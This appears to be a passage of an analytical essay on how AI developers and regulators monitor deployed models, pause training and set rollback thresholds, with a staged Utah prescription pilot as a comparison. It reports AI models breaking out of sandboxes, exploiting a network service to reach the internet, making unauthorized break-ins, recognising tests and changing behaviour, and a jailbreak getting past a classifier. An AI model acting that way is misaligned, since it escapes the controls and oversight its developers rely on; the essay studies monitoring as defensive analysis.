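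The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Public access returned the next day, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were probably adequate, and the suspension was useful mainly because it gave officials time to find this out.

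The case also revealed a limit on slower monitoring. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. That is long enough for a classifier or a security researcher to flag a problem. But if the company deletes the data on day 31, nobody can match a hospital report that arrives after 45 days with the conversation it concerns.

California relied on a record of many incidents instead of a single report when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Eighty incidents are harder to dismiss as chance than one, but to judge whether the rate is high, a court would also need to know how many runs OpenAI's models completed, how serious each incident was,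 and how thoroughly the company had searched compared with its rivals.

### Pausing because the monitoring is too weak

After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Anthropic paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, which are meant to keep a model away from outside systems. An incident prompted the pause, but better monitoring was part of the condition for resuming.

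On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had responded with another pause, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI has also adopted some numerical rules for such cases. A run pauses automatically if staff have not resolved an alert within 30 minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Once someone orders a stop, a system called Control Room can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds. These are the clearest numerical triggers either company has described, and they would have helped on June 27, when staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. But they limit only the time between an alert and a response. In the Hugging Face case, they would not have shortened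 the nine days OpenAI took to connect the break-in with its own models.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. The pause will last until the classifiers improve. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

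The six-week delay in that headline is a separate decision to move the early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delay proactive rather than a response to an incident, and said he might extend it in January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

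Fixing the classifiers before the next release will make a later quiet period more informative. But outsiders cannot check whether the classifiers meet a standard that Anthropic has described only in words. With a measurable standard, everyone would know what had to happen before releases resumed. For example, the standard might require a classifier to miss fewer than 5% of planted misuse attempts. To show that with 95% confidence, the classifier would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted attempts.

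Amodei also announced that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. He proposed that legislation require perhaps 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The main purpose is to slow how quickly AI systems improve their successors. The wait also gives monitors time to report, but 14 days is short for that. Of the five incidents in 2026 whose delays appear in the first section, developers noticed only the Hugging Face break-in within 14 days. A 90-day wait would also have been long enough for the false police tip, which took 72 days to notice.

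Companies can also ask outsiders to test their monitors. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If the evaluators find that a monitor misses half of such behaviour, OpenAI will know how much less to rely on a lack of alerts from it.

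OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The public had never used the model, so OpenAI had no delayed reports to wait for and no users to move back to an older version. Tests like these can prevent a harm altogether, but only if someone thinks to test for it, and nobody had thought to test GPT-4o for sycophancy.

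### A staged rule for AI prescriptions

Utah has approved a release with explicit stages. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how the supervision loosens:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
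|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the damage a mistake can do. The stages are also easy for a regulator to verify, unlike a promise to expand when the company feels confident.

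However, the stages depend on the number of patients, not time. If 20 people a day used the service, it would reach its 100th patient on day 5 and its 500th on day 25. If a bad reaction typically took six weeks to develop and reach the company, the first report would arrive after about 840 people had received prescriptions. By then, doctors would already be checking only a sample. The state could prevent this by also requiring a minimum time at each stage.

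The reviews also examine decisions rather than outcomes. A reviewing doctor can see that the AI chose an unsuitable cream for the symptoms a patient described. But if the patient left out an allergy or a pregnancy, or if the rash was not acne, a doctor who read the same answers might make the same mistake. Those harms would emerge only when the patient returned, complained or saw somebody else. Phoning a sample of earlier patients each week would catch more of them than having a doctor review the paperwork.

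Rare harms would take even longer to detect. If none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the rule of three would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no reactions among the first 500 patients would be 61%.

Even obvious errors could go unnoticed for weeks once the weekly sampling began. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, each sample would have an 18% chance of including a wrong one. Doctors would find the first after five or six weeks on average, and they would need many more weeks to tell whether the error rate had risen.

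### What company policies require

Companies that train frontier models have written policies on catastrophic risk, but these give little guidance on combining reports from real use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the abilities and behaviour of the company's models, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must include test results, and Anthropic adds other evidence "as appropriate", which could include incidents and records of misuse.

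The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the risk anyway. The rules for these reports include no weights for different kinds of evidence, no correction for delayed reports of harm, and no number of incidents that would force a rollback.

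Anthropic uses numbers elsewhere in the policy. One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company defines as doubling the rate of progress. It gives a worked example of what that would mean for computing power and efficiency. A harm threshold would be no harder to define, although the company would need a normal rate of harm to compare with.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act, while its older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes layers of protection from training to deployment, including sandboxes, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. The company has also begun to require *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system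 is safe enough. It accepts that these slow its releases.

More recently, OpenAI argued that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits give better evidence together than any one does alone. It noted that audits do not show how common a problem is in real use, and that models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. These are sound reasons to use several sources, but the company still needs a rule for when the sources disagree, as they did over GPT-4o.

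METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the industry's policies by the elements they contain. Twelve include safeguards for deployed models, 11 include security for model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Quantitative benchmarks are prominent only in the policies of xAI and Magic. A benchmark measures how a model performs in a test, so a policy can use one without specifying how many harm reports should stop a release. Counting elements also doesn't distinguish a vague promise to monitor from a rule with a date and a number.

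### How old the evidence in a risk report can be

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on August 14. The report covered the company's models as of July 15, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap its policy allows. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Evidence from monitoring therefore changed the official assessment, but the scale uses words instead of numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the incidents doubled the estimated risk or multiplied it by ten.

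Anthropic found the first of its own break-ins on July 24, after the coverage date. The policy allows a report to include later information but does not guarantee that it is complete. The report could not have included the false police tip of July 18, because Anthropic did not discover the tip until late September.

The 30-day limit restricts the age of the assessment, but the evidence in it can be older. Because of the suspension, Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 17 days by July 15. A source with a 45-day delay, like the hospital reports in the invented example, would still have been in its blind period. Readers also have to rely on each report until the next one appears. If that takes six months, the assessment will be seven months old by then, and the latest fully reported insurance claims, which have a 90-day delay, will concern harms from about ten months earlier.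 Anthropic reduces this problem by promising a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model, but slow monitors have the least data on a new model.

METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment and published its findings on October 20, more than three months after the coverage date. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, it believed the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

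This criticism matters more than METR's agreement with the rating. If Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, a finding of low risk is weak evidence, just as an absence of reports is when a monitor's capture rate is unknown. If safety depends mainly on what the models cannot yet do, the finding will become outdated as the models improve.

### Reports that trigger a response

The Fable 5 dispute led to a proposal for treating reports from outsiders more consistently. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic said that it was drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

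- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic said it would respond to jailbreaks according to their severity. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to do devastating damage to banks or power grids, it would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks.

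The proposal leaves open how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability would score 0 on that measure, but could score 3 on each of the others if it works on many tasks, succeeds at the first attempt and is easy to find online. Adding the scores gives 9 out of 12, which looks serious, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying better reflects expected harm, because a jailbreak that adds no ability does no extra damage however widely it spreads. Multiplying would also have given Amazon's report a low score, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same.

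A similar system for ordinary users would need a different trigger, since one complaint about bad medical advice seldom justifies withdrawing a model. The trigger would have to be a number of verified complaints, compared with the number expected from the same amount of use. In the invented example, the company's threshold corresponds to 38 reports from all monitors by day 60. The company could publish that figure before the release, and the date when each slow monitor will first have data. It could also use the test that Dai and colleagues developed for complaints to add a second trigger for harm that falls mainly on one group. If the company publishes an exact threshold, saboteurs will know how many false complaints they need, so verifying the reports becomes more important.

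### Why companies prefer judgement

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy made a firmer promise. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It also said AI was changing too fast to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

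OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration. The company doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

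Critics reply that this leaves too much to companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic partly agrees. In its policy, it accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment and suggests that third parties should eventually judge. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and now wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

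The companies' own decisions show that their judgement is hard to predict. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced new safety practices for its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always intended to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By November Anthropic had paused its general releases. It may have been right both times, since its models and its knowledge of its classifiers had changed, but nobody outside the company could have predicted from its written policy what would make it change course.

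Competition and uncertainty are poor reasons for companies not to publish a rollback threshold for routine updates. Halting all development could let less careful rivals take the lead, but restoring last week's version of a chatbot gives them much less of an advantage, and OpenAI did it in a day. A company that is uncertain about its threshold can revise it before each release.

Fixed triggers have a serious weakness, which is that they miss problems nobody is measuring. OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy in GPT-4o, so no numerical threshold would have caught it, and the rollback depended on people noticing something they had not planned to look for. A written threshold should therefore set the point at which the company has to pause, and leave its staff free to act sooner.
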